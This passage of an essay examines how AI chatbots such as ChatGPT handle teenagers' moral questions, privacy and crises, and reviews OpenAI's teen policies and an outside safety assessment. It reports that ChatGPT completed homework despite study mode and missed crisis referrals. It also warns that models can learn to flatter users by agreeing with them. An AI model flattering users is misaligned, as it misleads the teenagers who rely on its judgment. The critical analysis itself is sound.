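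Memory also creates a record of the girl's worst moments, and of a friend's cheating, which the friend never agreed to share. It could tie her to opinions she would otherwise outgrow, as the artificial moral advisor might. A designer could reduce both problems by storing less. A note that she tends to overlook the other person's side would be enough to adjust the help without recording what she did or to whom. She should be able to read and delete the note. With so little stored, however, the assistant could not detect that she kept quarrelling with the same friend.

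Suggesting that the girl talk to someone works best before she has made up her mind, when an objection could still change it. The suggestion also has to be specific. A line about trusted adults at the end of every reply is easy to skip, whereas "Ask your friend whether she plans to own up" gives her something to find out. Many teenagers don't need this push, since most who ask a chatbot for advice also ask a parent. But others use AI to avoid these conversations. One young person told Hopelab, an American youth mental health non-profit, that "it would be probably better if I didn't use AI", because then they might be more comfortable speaking up about their feelings.

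### When she needs a direct answer

Suppose the friend in the exam case says she will hurt herself if the girl tells anyone about the cheating. The assistant should tell the girl to get an adult to her friend immediately, explain that no promise of secrecy covers this, and give her the number of a crisis line. It shouldn't ask her what loyalty requires, which she can think about when her friend is safe. Someone who knows that a classmate plans to bring a knife to school needs an equally direct answer.

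OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) takes a similar approach. It calls for extra care with certain subjects, including requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour, and says that ChatGPT should urge teenagers at imminent risk to contact emergency services or crisis resources.

Coercion and abuse also call for a direct answer. A boy whose former girlfriend threatens to share his pictures unless he sends more may ask whether he brought this on himself. He needs to hear that the threat is not his fault, that he should not send anything else, and where he can get help. The mixed reply could do harm here, because asking him to consider the absent person's side, or asking a child to see a beating from her father's point of view, would suggest that the victim shares the blame.

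The usual advice to talk to a parent can be dangerous. *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, describes a test in which adults posed as teenagers in crisis. One character, Amara, was a 14-year-old whose mother was dead and whose father abused her. One message, apparently hers, said that her father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. An assistant talking to a girl like Amara has to find out which adult is safe before it recommends one. The safe adult might be a teacher, an aunt or someone on a crisis line.

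A young person with no safe adult also has a stronger claim to a direct answer on ordinary moral questions. If an assistant withholds its opinion from the girl in the exam case, she can ask her mother. Amara can't, so withholding an opinion from her would leave her with less guidance than other teenagers get. The assistant should still ask what she thinks, since she needs practice in making moral judgments as much as anyone.

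### What OpenAI prescribes for teenagers

In its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI puts a high value on users' autonomy. It prefers to make as many of its instructions as possible defaults that users can override, partly to avoid being paternalistic, but it can set different rules for users of different ages. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI doesn't train models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because that would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This argument is about obeying instructions rather than giving moral advice, but a company that is wary of judging morality for everyone may also hesitate to have ChatGPT tell millions of teenagers who was in the wrong.

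In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, with four commitments:

- put teenagers' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals;
- encourage offline relationships and the use of trusted resources;
- neither condescend to teenagers nor treat them as adults;
- be transparent by setting clear expectations.

In the exam case, the commitment to offline relationships supports encouraging the girl to talk to her friend or a teacher. But the commitments don't settle whether ChatGPT should tell her what is right. It might treat her too much like an adult if it gives a verdict, or come across as condescending if it asks a string of questions.

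The December announcement comes closest to discussing moral growth when it quotes Arthur Evans, head of the American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft. Evans wants trusted adults to supervise young people's use of AI and discuss it with them, partly to encourage "independent thinking and skills". He means thinking in general, and he wants adults rather than the chatbot to encourage it.

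OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes how ChatGPT can guide teenagers through the steps of a learning task when they ask for a quick answer. If someone seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, a reminder directs them to study mode. Parents or teenagers can also set Study Hours, during which new chats start in that mode. Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT also should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

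OpenAI has therefore accepted that a direct answer can reduce how much a teenager learns. But it applies this only to schoolwork, and neither announcement mentions moral questions. A girl who asks whether she has to report a friend is not trying to shortcut an assignment, so the reminder does not obviously protect her. OpenAI has also started to publish how its models perform on tests for under-18s, which cover topics such as self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. A model could do well on all of these tests and still give teenagers moral verdicts without reasons.

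### An outside test

The Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT, about half before the August launch and half after. In October 2026, it rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to keep minors off it. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* separately rates ChatGPT high risk for how well it supports human connection.

The homework tests are the most relevant to moral advice. Testers used accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old to ask ChatGPT to complete a set of problems on Pythagoras' theorem and a history writing task. With study mode off, ChatGPT suggested the mode in 91% of the 80 runs but completed the assignment in all of them. Before the launch, it had completed about 80% of assignments. With study mode on, 43% of replies to the younger account and 90% of replies to the older one displayed a menu that included the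 option "Show me the answer". Testers could leave study mode during Study Hours just by deleting "@study" from the start of a message.

OpenAI told Fried (*Not safe for kids*, 2026) that this exit was intentional, and that it had decided to make Study Hours flexible instead of giving parents a lock after consulting education experts and teenagers. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether a teenager should be free to refuse tutoring than about the facts. The testers were trying to get answers, so their results show how easy it is to avoid the steps, but not how many teenagers do. The pupils in Tennessee who mostly ignored their tutor suggest that many would.

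In other tests, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance which mental health prompts called for a crisis referral. After the launch, ChatGPT gave no referral for more than a quarter of those prompts. OpenAI replied that, according to its own larger dataset, ChatGPT had shown hotline information to under-18s more often during the test period. That increase doesn't show whether the teenagers who needed a referral got one.

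Testers also created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent's account received an alert. OpenAI objected that the link takes several hours to become active, so much of this testing came too early. The Institute checked and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its interpretation but did not report how many accounts were in each group, so the delay might explain much of the result.

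The Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the new teen settings may not explain every difference in the before-and-after comparison. The Institute also didn't measure how closely its raters agreed. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, though this evidently didn't prevent a harsh rating.

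These tests of homework and crises don't measure moral growth. Scoring ChatGPT's replies can show whether a teenager could get an answer without effort, but researchers would have to test teenagers themselves to find out whether they reason better about right and wrong.

### Who should shape a teenager's judgment

A sixteen-year-old who asks for help with a problem involving a friend might reasonably object to getting a lesson in moral reasoning when an adult would get an answer. This is a strong objection to an assistant that withholds its opinion for her own good without telling her. It is much weaker if the assistant asks for her view, explains why it is asking, and then answers, because she only has to send one more message and a good friend would probably ask the same thing.

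Privacy matters because moral questions often contain confessions. OpenAI notifies parents only in limited high-risk situations and restricts what it shares. That seems right for ordinary quarrels, since a girl who thought her mother would hear about the cheating might not ask. The Institute wants faster alerts in emergencies and points to mental health apps for teenagers that phoned a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. But a call about a girl like Amara could reach the man she fears. Letting teenagers choose another adult in advance to receive alerts might help, although a parent who controls the account might object.

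Families also disagree about what children should learn. Some would put loyalty to a friend far above a school's rules, and others would tell the girl to speak to a religious leader first. An assistant that gave the same opinion to everyone would have more influence than any teacher. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, ChatGPT has a claimed total of more than a billion weekly users, and far more 9- to 17-year-olds mention it than any other consumer chatbot.

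Turiel's distinction between moral and conventional matters offers a partial answer. An assistant could be firm about serious harm and unfairness, which few traditions openly defend, and more reserved about customs and religious duties. It could ask an adolescent what their family or faith teaches about loyalty and why. Parents might welcome that, and adolescents generally accept that parents have authority over moral matters. But people disagree about what counts as harm. If a family is forcing a girl to marry, the assistant has to side with her, even if her parents see the marriage as a religious duty.

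Commercial pressure may be the hardest problem, because people tend to like replies that agree with them. A company whose assistant brings up the accused pupil risks losing the girl to a rival whose assistant doesn't. OpenAI promises never to use its own hidden instructions to deliberately make ChatGPT less objective, but a model can learn to flatter people without them.

Companies also compete to make their chatbots pleasant. Torney and Radesky found that teenagers could turn up ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm, even on an account with parental controls. Warmth alone may not distort teenagers' judgment, since tone made no significant difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. But warmth might make them more likely to ask ChatGPT instead of a friend next time.

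Outside checks could reduce the pressure, because every company would have to meet the same standard. SB 1119, the California bill that O'Leary supports, provides for independent audits and limits on advertising targeted at young people. Auditors could describe the same quarrel to an assistant from each person's side and count how often it tells both that they were right. They could also check whether it asks for the user's view before giving its own, and whether it stops asking when someone is in danger.
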